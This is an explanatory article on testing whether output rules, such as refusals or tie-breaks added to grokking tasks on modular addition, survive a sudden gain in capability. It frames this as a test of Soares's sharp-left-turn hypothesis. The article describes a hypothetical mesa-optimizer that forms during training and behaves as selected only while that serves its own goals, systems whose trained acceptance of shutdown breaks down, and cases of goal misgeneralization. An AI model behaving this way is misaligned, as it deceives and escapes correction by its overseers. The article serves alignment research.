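# Output rules on algorithmic tasks as stand-ins for values, goals or preferences

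## Grokking, the sharp left turn, and the need for a stand-in

Grokking is delayed generalization in a neural network. The network fits its training data early and only much later, often abruptly, starts to answer correctly on examples it wasn't trained on. A group mostly from OpenAI first reported grokking in 2022, in small networks learning arithmetic tables. It has since become a standard case for studying how networks go from memorizing to generalizing.

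Grokking also interests people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. One worry is that an AI's abilities might improve suddenly and widely while its good behavior fails to keep up. A tiny network that suddenly becomes competent seems like a way to study this with little compute, but it is hard to say what would count as alignment in a network that only adds numbers.

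### Learning to add modulo 113

Modular addition is clock arithmetic. With a modulus of p = 113, sums of 113 or more wrap around, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. Each of the two operands runs from 0 to 112, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, each with one right answer. An experimenter trains the network on a random subset of the pairs and uses the held-out pairs only to test whether it has learned addition or just memorized a list of answers. Random guessing gets less than 1% of the held-out pairs right.

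The network receives the numbers as bare symbols, so nothing in the input shows that 8 comes after 7. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), the first report of the effect, compares the task to a Sudoku because the network sees part of a table and has to fill in the blanks. The network must work out any order among the symbols from the equations. PAIR, a research group at Google, calls modular addition "essentially the fruit fly of grokking". Its demonstration uses p = 67 and a network of 24 neurons.

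The best-known run in the 2022 report used division modulo 97, with half the table for training. Accuracy on the training pairs was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out pairs hardly changed until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues deliberately extended this run to show how late generalization can begin, so the gap is larger than usual. The gap also depends heavily on the amount of data. On another table, which combines permutations of five objects, they trained on a quarter to a third of the entries and found that removing 1% of the training data raised the median time to generalization by 40–50%. With plenty of data, training and held-out accuracy rise more or less together. On some tables, the networks never generalized. With x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorized, even when trained on 95% of the entries.

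So grokking occurs only within a range of settings, which an experimenter has to find. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) changed the settings and induced grokking on images, language and molecules, where it does not normally stand out. They also eliminated it on the arithmetic tasks where it does.

### What happens inside during the delay

From outside, nothing seems to happen during the long wait. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined the inside of a network to see what it was doing during that time. Their main network was a one-layer transformer, a very small relative of the networks behind language models. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 pairs (roughly 3,830) for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. Held-out accuracy rose sharply after about 10,000 epochs.

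They began with the finished network and worked out its method. It places each operand on a circle, as an angle, and adds angles. For a frequency w = 2πk/113, with k a whole number, the network represents a and b by their sines and cosines and combines them with the school identity

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb).

It then gives each candidate answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer. With a single frequency, the cosine for the right answer would be only about 0.0015 higher than the next highest, so the network adds up the scores from five frequencies, which reinforce one another at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere. Performance fell to chance when the researchers deleted those five frequencies, but improved slightly when they deleted the other 95%.

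Knowing the method gave them two gauges to read off during training. Both use the loss, the measure of error that training pushes down. For the first they removed the five frequencies from the network's outputs and measured the loss on the training pairs, which shows how well the network would do on memory alone. For the second they kept only the five frequencies, which shows how good the general method already is. Read together, the gauges split training into three phases:

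- **Memorization, up to epoch 1,400.** The network learns the training pairs, and removing the five frequencies costs it nothing.
- **Circuit formation, epochs 1,400 to 9,400.** Training loss and held-out loss both stay flat. Yet removing the five frequencies does more and more damage, so the network is shifting its training answers from memory to the general method. (A circuit is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation.)
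- **Cleanup, epochs 9,400 to 14,000.** The memorized material shrinks away and held-out loss suddenly drops.

The sudden jump comes in the third phase, after the general circuit has formed. Until cleanup removes the leftover memorized answers, they presumably outweigh the circuit's output on unseen pairs. The transition (the stretch of training in which held-out accuracy rises from near chance to near perfect) is abrupt in the network's answers but gradual in its weights, which matters for any comparison with a sudden gain in capability. The gauges did not let the researchers predict when the jump would happen, and the researchers could not have built them without first analyzing the finished network.

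Weight decay is a training setting that shrinks all the weights slightly toward zero at every step. This penalizes large weights, so a network tends to drop a solution that relies on them once it has learned one that performs equally well with smaller weights.

On this account weight decay drives the whole process, since the general circuit solves the task with smaller weights than a memorized list. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularization, meaning a technique that limits overfitting. But the million-step run of 2022 grokked without weight decay. The two results may be compatible, since that run was far longer and some optimizers seem to have a regularizing effect of their own. *A Survey on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026) reports experiments in which networks grokked even while training pushed their weights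 to grow, and concludes that several mechanisms may be at work at different stages. Weight decay is still the leading explanation for these particular networks, but anyone who adds their own rule to a grokking task should vary the weight-decay setting.

### The sharp left turn

The sharp left turn is a hypothesis about much larger systems. Nate Soares proposed it in the 2022 post *A central AI alignment problem*, while he was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on alignment theory. He expects that a team will eventually train an AI whose abilities generalize far beyond its training, enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering. He argues that its alignment will turn out, at the same time, to have been shallow.

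He illustrates this with an imaginary company that trains its systems in games and simulations, where they follow instructions given in English. They let designated characters remove them from a game, which stands for accepting shutdown, and they avoid strip-mining the landscape. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the systems' abilities grow rapidly, and their trained acceptance of shutdown breaks down while their trained skills remain.

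Soares argues that capabilities would survive where alignment fails because good capabilities form something like an "attractor well". Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, and a simple logical structure underlies those lessons, much as the laws of arithmetic underlie facts about bags of apples. A system that improves in almost any way moves toward that structure. But the structure leaves open what the system is trying to achieve, and Soares sees no comparable well that would pull its objectives toward the ones its designers wanted. Worse, skill at pursuing objectives tends to work against restraints, because a system can achieve almost any objective better if nobody switches it off.

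Many readers know a different version of the asymmetry from MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of difficulties that Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky published the same year. Yudkowsky argues that the world corrects errors of capability but not errors of value. When a system holds a wrong belief, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions", and training repairs the fault. Nothing similarly corrects an objective that agrees with the training signal on every tested case but departs from it elsewhere. The two versions support each other, but Soares's is about how many ways there are to reach the same skills, while Yudkowsky's is about which mistakes get corrected. An experiment could therefore be evidence about one and not the other.

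The evidence for either is thin. Soares says he is summarizing his point, not arguing for it, and the only real case he offers is human evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors for reproductive success, and once humans could reason well they invented contraception. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that the human leap had causes peculiar to evolution. Animals learn an enormous amount within their lifetimes, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, and selection passes on only slight changes in inherited traits. AI training does not lose its progress this way, so the human leap is a poor guide to how AI will develop. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, also presents the opposite thesis, that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities. It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how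 closely people will supervise the AI, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

Soares concedes that people have already seen most of the early evidence he expects, and he is not reassured when a language model answers moral questions well. He also admits that skeptics are liable to stay skeptical until it is too late, so his hypothesis badly needs an experimental test.

### Why grokking looked like a laboratory version

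In these small networks, the jump happens at a roughly predictable time, and experimenters can produce it at will. A run fits on a single graphics processor, so they can repeat it with many random starting points. They can also work out how the trained network computes its answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behavior. Researchers in that field have seldom explained a network as completely as they have explained those trained on modular addition. Neel Nanda told the podcast AXRP (2023) that he had tried very hard to understand the network at the end of training, and that what happened during training then "just fell out". This is close to ideal for someone who wants to know what happens to an alignment property during a leap in capability, because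 they can inspect the network before, during and after the leap.

Even the imagery fits. Soares compares growing capability to the development of arithmetic, which steamrolls earlier arithmetic errors.

A more speculative argument links grokking directly to the danger of mesa-optimizers. An optimizer searches among options for the ones that score best on some criterion, and a mesa-optimizer is one that arises inside a network as a by-product of training. Suppose a system learns by reward to act in a rich environment and has memorized a long, intricate policy (a mapping from what it observes to the actions it takes). Somewhere in the network, a small circuit forms that detects regularities and plans. At first its plans match the memorized policy in only a few simple situations. Using the planner for those situations still makes the network simpler if the memorized actions for them take up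 more room than the planner plus a rule for when to use it. Regularization favors this simplification. As the planner improves, it takes over more situations until it runs most of the system, perhaps quite suddenly.

Training has selected this planner only for agreeing with the old policy in the situations that came up, so what it would pursue in other situations is arbitrary. If it is also much more capable than the machinery it replaced, it might work out what it was selected for and act that way for as long as doing so serves its goals.

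This is a coherent account of how ordinary training could produce a sharp left turn, but the observations behind it support much less. The circuit in the modular-addition network computes sines and cosines and doesn't search, so it isn't an example of an optimizer. The step from memorized policy to planner relies on the idea that simpler solutions displace bulkier ones, which is well supported in one family of small networks but contested beyond it. Those networks are also trained repeatedly on the same few thousand examples, which is quite unlike how a large language model is trained.

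Grokking also differs from the sharp left turn in that the network generalizes to pairs from the same table as its training pairs, whereas Soares has in mind abilities that reach far outside the training environment. Yudkowsky doubts toy versions in general. In the MIRI list, he accepts that researchers could deliberately cause some late-arriving problems early and study them, but he expects patches that work in a toy domain to break in a far more intelligent system.

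### What the task leaves out

An experimenter who sets those doubts aside and wants to run the test anyway can easily measure capability as accuracy on held-out pairs. The experimenter also has to define what counts as alignment in this setting before testing whether it survives.

The restraints in Soares's imaginary company involve a system that acts and a world that can go better or worse for somebody. Modular addition has neither. If the network answers 37, the next pair of numbers is the same as it would have been, and nobody gains or loses. The task therefore contains nothing for a network to be aligned with. The experimenter has to add a stand-in, and the only place to put it is the table of answers.

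The result is an output rule, a constraint stated only in terms of which output should follow which input. The experimenter might demand a special "refuse" token for certain operands, for instance, or favor one of two equally correct answers. Such a rule is a stand-in, a measurable thing studied in place of the thing one wants to know about. What one wants to know about goes by several names, which are easy to run together:

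- A **goal** is an outcome that a system's actions are directed at, although accounts differ on what this requires.
- A **preference** is a ranking of options that shows in choices among different sets of options.
- A **value** is a standard that guides action across situations and shows most clearly when it conflicts with another.

No published experiment appears to have followed an output rule through grokking. The closest thing in the alignment literature is a thought experiment by Yudkowsky. He compares training a capable system to accept correction with training a system that has absorbed the common core of arithmetic to answer, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. He thinks training could instill this for a limited range of problems, but that it would very probably break on new problems far outside that range.

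The closest example in the grokking literature is a hybrid operation table that Power and colleagues tested, in which x is divided by y when y is odd and y is subtracted from x when y is even. Their networks learned to generalize on it. A person reading the table could call either half the task and the other half the exception, but the network receives only symbols and their answers. If an experimenter writes "refuse when y is even" into the same table, the network still gets nothing else to distinguish the refusals from the sums.

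## Writing the output rule

Adding an output rule to modular addition means editing cells in its table of answers. The choice of cells determines what a network can learn about the rule, how early it can learn it, and whether a competent violation (giving the answer that would be correct without the rule) is possible. The rules below are constructed examples with p = 113. The counts are exact, but claims about how a network would behave under these rules are inferences from proofs and experiments on similar tasks.

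| Rule | Pairs covered | Share of all 12,769 pairs | What settles an unseen pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operand refusal: refuse if either operand is one of ten residues | 113² − 103² = 2,160 | 16.9% | one operand |
| Answer refusal: refuse if the sum is one of ten residues | 10 × 113 = 1,130 | 8.8% | the sum |
| Random refusal: refuse on an arbitrary list of pairs | 2,160 | 16.9% | nothing |
| Combination refusal: refuse if both operands belong to a set of 36 | 36² = 1,296 | 10.1% | both operands |
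| Tie-break: of two correct square roots, give the smaller | 56 × 113 = 6,328 | 49.6% | the sum |

The rest of the setup, including training on 30% of the pairs, follows Nanda and colleagues. The refusal rules need one extra output, "refuse", in addition to the 113 numbers.

### Refusing by operand, by answer or at random

Operand refusal is the easiest rule to learn. Each forbidden symbol occurs in 225 pairs, about 68 of which land in the training set, and the answer is always "refuse". The network only has to associate ten symbols strongly with "refuse", which it can do without any addition. Compliance on held-out pairs should therefore be high early, probably well before the transition. This order suits a test of the sharp left turn, since Soares also imagines good behavior coming before the leap in capability.

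Under answer refusal, a single operand gives no information about when to refuse, because each operand produces each forbidden sum with exactly one partner. If 37 is on the forbidden list, 100 produces it only when paired with 50. A network that has only memorized its training pairs can't apply this rule to new ones. It must learn addition before it can refuse correctly on unseen pairs, and the two abilities should appear at about the same time. An experimenter could truthfully report that compliance rose through the transition, but the network did not comply on unseen pairs beforehand, so the transition had no compliance there to destroy.

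Answer refusal gives ten different sums the same label, which doesn't seem to be an obstacle to learning. In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) worked out by hand the weights that let a two-layer network add modulo p, and extended the solution to many functions of a sum. For (a + b)², where two different sums share each nonzero answer, his formula handles only one of the two and is right about half the time. The network he trained on the same task learned to handle both.

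For random refusal, the experimenter draws 2,160 pairs at random. About 650 of them fall in the training set, and these give no information about which held-out pairs are also on the list. An operand rule can be specified in 46 bits, since there are about 6 × 10¹³ ways to choose ten residues out of 113, but the random list takes about 8,400 bits. For any unseen pair, the sum is the better guess because it is right 83% of the time, so a network that generalizes well will break the random refusal rule on nearly every held-out pair on the list.

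Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained two-layer networks on modular addition after replacing some of the training answers with random numbers. In one set of runs, they used half the addition table for training and corrupted 35% of those answers. Without regularization, the network memorized the corrupted answers and still got nearly all held-out sums right. With enough weight decay, it gave the true sum even on training pairs with a corrupted answer. Training and held-out accuracy both rose to a high level first. Then the network lost the memorized answers, and training accuracy dropped suddenly to about the share of training answers that were still correct. The researchers could also find the neurons responsible for the memorized answers and remove them without harming accuracy on held-out sums.

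So someone who tracked random refusals only on the training pairs might see a network grok addition and then abruptly stop refusing. Weight decay removing arbitrary exceptions would be enough to explain this, even though it would look like a small-scale sharp left turn. Random refusal is still a useful control because it shows how quickly a network loses refusals that it can only memorize.

### When there is no answer to withhold

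Operand refusal has the serious flaw that it prevents the network from learning the values of forbidden symbols. The network can learn a symbol's value only from the equations that contain it, and if 8 is forbidden, every one of those equations has the answer "refuse". So when the network refuses 8 + 5, it can't work out the answer 13 and therefore isn't withholding it.

In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that if an experimenter renames the operands in the training data, training a two-layer network from random starting weights produces statistically the same network with its operands renamed. They describe the result as holding broadly across architectures, and extend it to optimizers such as Adam. If 8 and 50 are both on the forbidden list, swapping them turns every pair that contained 8 into one that contains 50, and the answer is still "refuse". The network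 must therefore treat 8 and 50 alike, on average over starting weights and random choices of training pairs.

This limits the rate of competent violations. Suppose the experimenter blocks the "refuse" output and takes the highest-scoring number for a forbidden operand plus some allowed operand b. A given number has the same probability of coming out for each of the ten forbidden operands, but the ten correct answers are all different. The ten probabilities of a correct answer therefore sum to at most 1, so average accuracy is at most 10%. Mohamadi and colleagues don't discuss refusal, but the bound follows from the symmetry they prove. An experimenter who found almost no competent violations under this rule would have learned very little.

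The argument doesn't hold for a network that uses the same vector for a number as an input and as an output, because such a network could learn about 8 from sums such as 3 + 5 = 8. Nanda and colleagues kept the two sets of vectors separate, so their network couldn't do this.

Answer refusal has the same flaw on the output side. When 37 is a forbidden sum, the output symbol 37 is never the right answer during training. The network may represent that sum correctly, but nothing connects it to the symbol 37 rather than to any of the other nine unused symbols. The theorem also covers renaming outputs, so the ceiling is again 10%.

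### Repairing the refusal rules

Combination refusal fixes both problems. The network refuses only when both operands belong to a chosen set of 36. Each symbol in the set still has a numerical answer when paired with any of the 77 symbols outside it. About 23 of those pairs are in the training set for each position, so the network has examples from which to learn the symbol's value. Every possible sum also occurs among the allowed pairs. The rule remains simple, since each of the 36 symbols can add one unit toward "refuse" and two units can trigger it.

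A network that has learned addition under this rule could in principle give the right sum on a forbidden pair. Its refusal would then be withholding, but only in the sense that it has an ability its output doesn't show, with no implication of intent. The experimenter still has to check for that ability by blocking "refuse" and taking the highest-scoring number. Training on refusals lowers the scores of all the numbers on those pairs, so the correct sum may not score highest.

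Another fix is to teach all the sums first and introduce refusals afterwards, so that the network has the ability before it is trained on the rule. The transition is also over by then, though, so such a run can show how refusal is added to an existing skill but not whether a rule persists while the network acquires that skill.

A flag token avoids this problem. The experimenter adds an input symbol with two settings, on and off, which doubles the table to 25,538 inputs. With the flag off, the answer to every pair is its sum, and with the flag on, the ten forbidden operands lead to refusal as before. The network can now learn the value of 8 from the flag-off half of the table, and the experimenter can compare the same pair under both settings. Both versions of a pair should go together into either the training data or the held-out data. Otherwise the network might memorize 8 + 5 = 13 from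 the flag-off version in training, and the held-out flag-on version would no longer test it on an unseen sum.

The hybrid table of Power and colleagues, where the operation depends on whether y is odd, suggests that small networks can learn a switch of this kind. The drawback of the flag is that the rule becomes one of two modes selected by the input, rather than a restraint the network has to maintain on its own. Combination refusal looks like the better choice for a first experiment, with the flag version as a check that the network has the ability.

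### One of two square roots

A tie-break rule picks between correct answers and involves no refusal. Ordinary addition has only one correct answer per pair, so this rule needs a different task. One option is to ask for a number x with x² = a + b modulo 113. For 3 + 5, both 11 and −11 (which is 102 modulo 113) work, because 121 − 113 = 8. Of the 112 nonzero residues, half are squares with two roots each and half have no root. This gives 6,328 pairs whose sum has two roots, 113 whose sum has only the root 0, and 6,328 whose sum has none. The experimenter can drop the rootless pairs or give them a "none" output, but with the second option a network that always answers "none" scores 49.6%.

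Suppose the labels always give the smaller root, a number from 1 to 56. Under standard training, this rule defines a task with one right answer for each input, although it looks like a preference between two equally good answers. The cross-entropy loss for each example is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the label, and it doesn't depend on where the rest of the probability goes. For the input 8, the label is 11 and the other root is 102. If the network puts 1% on 11 and 98% on 102, the loss is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. The loss is the same if the 98% goes to 47, which isn't a root of 8, so training penalizes the other root exactly as it penalizes an error.

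Under the smaller-root rule, numbers from 57 to 112 never appear as labels, so the network can learn to avoid them before it can find the root for a single unseen input pair. Compliance measured by how rarely the network gives a number above 56 would look excellent from early in training. The network also doesn't learn any notion of "smaller" from this rule. There are 2⁵⁶ ways to pick one root from each of the 56 pairs of roots, and they are all the same task because the names of the outputs make no difference to training. A better rule would make the choice depend on an operand, for instance by requiring the smaller root when a is in a chosen half of the residues and the larger root otherwise. Then 11 and 102 would both occur as answers for input pairs that sum to 8, and the network could give a genuine root that the rule excludes.

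*PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of feedback: the full set of correct answers, a verdict on an answer the learner proposes, and one correct answer chosen by a demonstrator. It describes a task that can be learned from a single example with its full set of correct answers but can't be learned from demonstrations, because a demonstrator who never shows a particular answer can hide whether it is correct. Labels that always give the smaller root are demonstrations of this kind. A learner that sees only 11 for pairs that sum to 8 can't tell whether 102 is wrong or just less favored.

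### Mixing the labels

The experimenter could instead give the smaller root as the label in a proportion q of cases and the larger root in the rest. If the labels are drawn afresh on every pass through the data, the expected loss on a two-root pair is

−q·ln p(smaller) − (1 − q)·ln p(larger).

The loss is lowest when the network assigns probability q to the smaller root and 1 − q to the larger. With q = 0.8, the loss can't fall below about 0.50, and a perfectly trained network gives the smaller root 80% of the time if the experimenter samples its answers. If the experimenter always takes the highest-scoring answer, the network gives the smaller root every time. The apparent strength of the preference therefore depends on how the experimenter selects answers from the network's output.

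The mixture at least teaches the network that both roots can occur, but the proportion it learns is just the proportion in the labels. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) describe this type of training as cloning the demonstrator's distribution of answers, which they distinguish from learning to be correct. They show that when there are only a few candidates for what counts as correct, but the demonstrator chooses among correct answers in a complicated way, training by cross-entropy may fail to teach a model to answer correctly, while a method aimed at correctness succeeds.

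Drawing each label once and keeping it fixed changes the experiment, because the network can then memorize which root goes with which training pair, much as the networks of Doshi and colleagues memorized corrupted answers. With strong weight decay, it might instead ignore the minority labels and learn to give only the majority root, so an 80% mixture could look like an absolute preference.

### Accepting both roots and favoring one

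To separate correctness from preference, the loss has to treat both roots as correct. Adding the cross-entropy losses for the two roots doesn't do this, because a network that puts nearly all its probability on one root still gets a large loss from the other. Nandwani, Jindal and colleagues (2020) found this problem in puzzles with several solutions, in *Neural Learning of One-of-Many Solutions for Combinatorial Problems in Structured Output Spaces*. A Sudoku network solved 96% of puzzles with one solution but less than 25% of those with several. They discuss several alternatives, including a loss that counts only the solution closest to the network's current answer and one based on the total probability of all correct answers. For the square roots, the total-probability loss is −ln P, where P = p(smaller) + p(larger).

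Gromov doesn't treat this task, but applying his formula to it gives each output x a score that peaks when x² = a + b. The roots 11 and 102 therefore get the same score, which suggests that a tie between them is natural here, and something other than the formula would have to break it.

The loss −ln P can accidentally make a network favour one acceptable answer over the others. *Towards Unbiased Exploration in Partial Label Learning* (Zombori, Rissaki and colleagues, 2023) shows that this loss leads to a winner-take-all outcome when there is no other supervision, because it pushes each accepted answer up in proportion to the probability that answer already has. In the paper's toy example, which had 100 outputs and three acceptable ones, the acceptable output with the highest starting probability ended up with all the probability. A network trained to accept either root may therefore settle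 firmly on one, depending on its random starting weights, even though the experimenter didn't ask for a choice. The toy example had only one training input, and it isn't clear what happens when thousands of pairs share the same weights. An experimenter would need many runs with different starting weights to measure how lopsided the choice is before adding any preference.

A separate signal can then favor the smaller root. One constructed version is

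loss = −ln P − λ·ln(p(smaller) / P).

The first term rewards giving either root, and the second rewards the smaller root's share of their combined probability. At λ = 0, only correctness counts. At λ = 1, the two terms combine into −ln p(smaller), which is ordinary cross-entropy on the smaller root. In the earlier comparison, setting λ = 0.1 gives a loss of 0.47 with 98% of the probability on the larger root and 1% on the smaller. The loss is 3.98 with 98% on a wrong number and 1% on each root. The training signal now penalizes the less favored answer slightly and an incorrect one heavily, a distinction the plain labels did not make.

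With this design, the experimenter can also remove the preference signal before the transition and check afterwards which root the network gives on unseen pairs. But a choice that persists would be only weak evidence of a robust preference, because winner-take-all training tends to widen any lead the smaller root already has. Zombori and colleagues' Libra-loss is a useful comparison because it keeps the ratio between accepted answers constant when no other supervision acts on them. If the choice holds under −ln P but fades under Libra-loss, −ln P was probably keeping it in place.

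## What a goal, preference or value requires beyond an output rule

If a network obeys one of these rules on every held-out pair, whether it has a goal depends on what "goal" means, and researchers disagree widely about that. Some apply the term to any competent habit, while others reserve it for systems that search internally for outputs that meet an objective. Two of the constructed rules are worth testing against each account. One is combination refusal, where the network refuses when both operands belong to a set of 36. The other is the tie-break that favors the smaller of two square roots.

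### Goals as competent habits

In goal misgeneralization, a system keeps its capability in a new situation but pursues something other than the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) argues that this can happen in any learning system. The paper calls a model capable of a task if someone can quickly tune it to perform the task well, for instance with a new prompt or a little extra training. It calls the model's behavior consistent with a goal if the model already performs the corresponding task well without tuning. This definition doesn't require the model to represent the goal internally or desire to achieve it.

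Their example closest to an output rule on an arithmetic table uses Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. They prompted Gopher without training it further. The prompt describes a computer system that is excellent at arithmetic, asks for the values of unknown variables, and gives the value of an expression once it has them all. Ten sample dialogues follow, each with exactly two unknowns that take values from −9 to 9. In one, the user wants the value of q + f. The computer asks for q and gets 1, asks for f and gets 8, and answers 9.

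The researchers then tried expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns, and measured how likely Gopher was to continue with a question or an answer. Gopher produced questions about the values it needed when there were one or three unknowns, but it also produced questions when there were none. Given 6 + 2, it produced a question about the value of 6, and it gave the answer 8 only after the user had typed 6. Given 9 − 8, it produced a question about the value of 8.

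The intended goal was to compute the expression with as few questions as possible. Shah and colleagues describe the goal Gopher followed as asking at least one question and then computing. Both goals fit the ten dialogues, because each had two unknowns to ask about. The opening description favored the intended goal, since 6 isn't an unknown variable, but it didn't stop the redundant questions. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), a summary for general readers, states flatly that the model always queries the user at least once.

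Gopher's answers were right in all three of the paper's sample dialogues without unknowns. In all three with three unknowns, its questions covered every value, but its sums were wrong. This is a tiny sample, but it suggests that the questioning generalized better than the arithmetic, and that an inability to add doesn't explain the redundant questions.

The best argument for defining goals this way is practical. A system that competently does the wrong thing can cause more damage than one that breaks down, whatever is going on inside it. In another of the paper's examples, an agent in a 3D world learned to follow an expert partner to a series of spheres. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed and scored far worse than a random policy. People can look for such failures without first settling what the agent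 represents.

Some readers of the Gopher example objected that "goal" fits it awkwardly. A language model predicts the next piece of text, and in all ten dialogues a question comes straight after the expression, so a question is a likely continuation. On this reading, Gopher matched a pattern badly, as language models sometimes do, and its failure is one of capability. Shah and colleagues can accept this account of the mechanism because their definition doesn't depend on one. But the objection still matters because of what readers infer from the word "goal". If a person has the goal of asking a question, we expect them to try again when someone ignores it, or to find another way of asking. The Gopher experiment didn't test for such behavior.

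An output rule on the addition table can be ambiguous in the same way as Gopher's prompt. In a constructed example, the experimenter divides the 36 symbols of combination refusal into two groups of 18 and leaves the 648 pairs that fall within a single group out of the training data, so that every forbidden pair in the data mixes the two groups. The rules "refuse when both operands belong to the 36" and "refuse when the operands come from different groups" therefore give the same outputs on all the training data. If the trained network gives correct sums for pairs within a group, and a little tuning would make it refuse them, then on this account it has misgeneralized a goal.

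The tie-break rule qualifies as a goal just as easily, because a network that gives the smaller root whenever a sum has two roots performs the task "give the smaller root" well. "Give a root" is also one of its goals, since Shah and colleagues allow several goals to fit the same behavior. If the network starts giving larger roots after the transition, it loses the first goal and keeps the second.

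### Telling ability and aim apart

Shah and colleagues extend their account to image classifiers. In one earlier experiment, researchers trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, deliberately choosing wolf pictures that all had snow in them. The classifier then answered "wolf" whenever a picture contained snow. One can interpret this as a misgeneralized goal of detecting snow, or as a failure to learn to recognize wolves.

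Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, think this kind of ambiguity is hard to resolve in supervised learning, where each training input comes with its correct output. Their example is adversarial images, which people alter slightly to fool a classifier. Researchers disagree about whether the resulting mistakes are bugs or responses to real features of the data. In reinforcement learning, a system takes actions in an environment and learns from a numerical reward. Capability corresponds roughly to understanding how the environment works, and the goal corresponds to the reward.

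This is a strong argument because an experimenter can move the reward in a maze without changing the corridors, which determine where each step leads. If the system then gets stuck, its capability has failed. If it walks efficiently to the old location, as some of the researchers' maze agents did, it is still capable but is not pursuing the intended goal. Their formal definition requires low reward in the new environment and behavior that looks more like the pursuit of some other reward than like the output of an unoptimized device. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable as environments grow and that some systems are not clearly either agents or devices.

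The addition table has no counterpart to the corridors. The same labels define both the right answer and the answer the experimenter wants. If the network gives 13 for a forbidden pair such as 8 + 5, it may not have learned that the pair is forbidden, or it may carry that information internally but still give the sum the higher score. The tuning test might help, since a network that had already learned the distinction should need very little training to start refusing again. But combination refusal is so simple that a network could probably learn it from scratch almost as fast, and there is no agreed threshold for "quickly".

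The tie-break rule has the same difficulty. If the network outputs the larger root on an unseen pair, it might have lost the preference, or it might be able to find roots but never have learned to tell which is smaller. It has no environment in which it could show separately that it can tell smaller from larger.

### Outputs selected for their effects

The philosopher Patrick Butlin gives a different reason for treating reinforcement learning as special. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) starts from Fred Dretske's theory of action, which has three conditions:

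- The system has internal states of some type that correlate with a feature of its environment.
- It learns to produce a certain type of output when it is in those states.
- It learns this partly because the states correlate with that feature.

A bird that learns to eat red pellets satisfies these conditions. Its visual system enters a particular state when red pellets are in view, pecking in that state brings food, and learning connects the state to the pecking. Dretske would say that the bird now pecks because it thinks there are red pellets in front of it.

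Butlin points out that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, also satisfies all three. Some pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas, and training connects it to the output "panda" because of that correlation. A network that learns combination refusal satisfies them too, if some internal pattern tracks whether both operands belong to the set. Yet AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue anything. It performs a function, but that isn't enough to make it an agent, since a heart performs a function without being one.

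He therefore adds that the learning process must be sensitive to instrumental value. The system has to learn to produce outputs because of what they make possible later, which requires information about how its outputs affect its next inputs. A standard method called Q-learning shows how this works. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in state s, and corrects the estimate by a fraction of

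R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Here R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is the best action available there, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose an action brings no immediate reward but leads to a state where the best action has an estimated value of 10. With γ = 0.9 and a current estimate of 4, the correction term is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5, so the estimate rises and the system comes to favor the action because of the state it leads to.

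Neither output rule can meet this condition, because the network's answer never affects which pair comes next. Replacing the labels with rewards wouldn't help. Butlin denies that systems for bandit problems are generally agents. In these problems, a learner discovers which of several options gives the most reward, but its choices don't change the state of the environment. A network rewarded for each correct sum would be much like these systems.

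Gopher's question does bring a reply, but Butlin holds that language models trained only to predict text aren't agents, even though their outputs become part of their inputs when people use them. Their outputs had no such effect during training, so the models couldn't learn to exploit it. An output rule can still produce what he calls a function. A feature of a network has a function when training preserves it because of its effects. The part of the network that triggers "refuse" can have the function of producing refusals without the network having a goal.

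A weakness of this view is that whether a network has goals depends on its history. Someone could use supervised learning to copy the behavior of a reinforcement-learning agent, and Butlin accepts that the copy would not be an agent. Two networks could have identical weights and differ in whether they have goals. This may be right as philosophy, but the distinction doesn't help an experimenter predict what a network will do next, because the weights don't reflect it.

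### What would happen if actions had different effects

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) look for goals in how a system would behave if circumstances were different. They propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets a price to maximize profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

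Their main illustration is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but ice makes it slip the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If someone swaps the cheese's probabilities and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it should switch to left.

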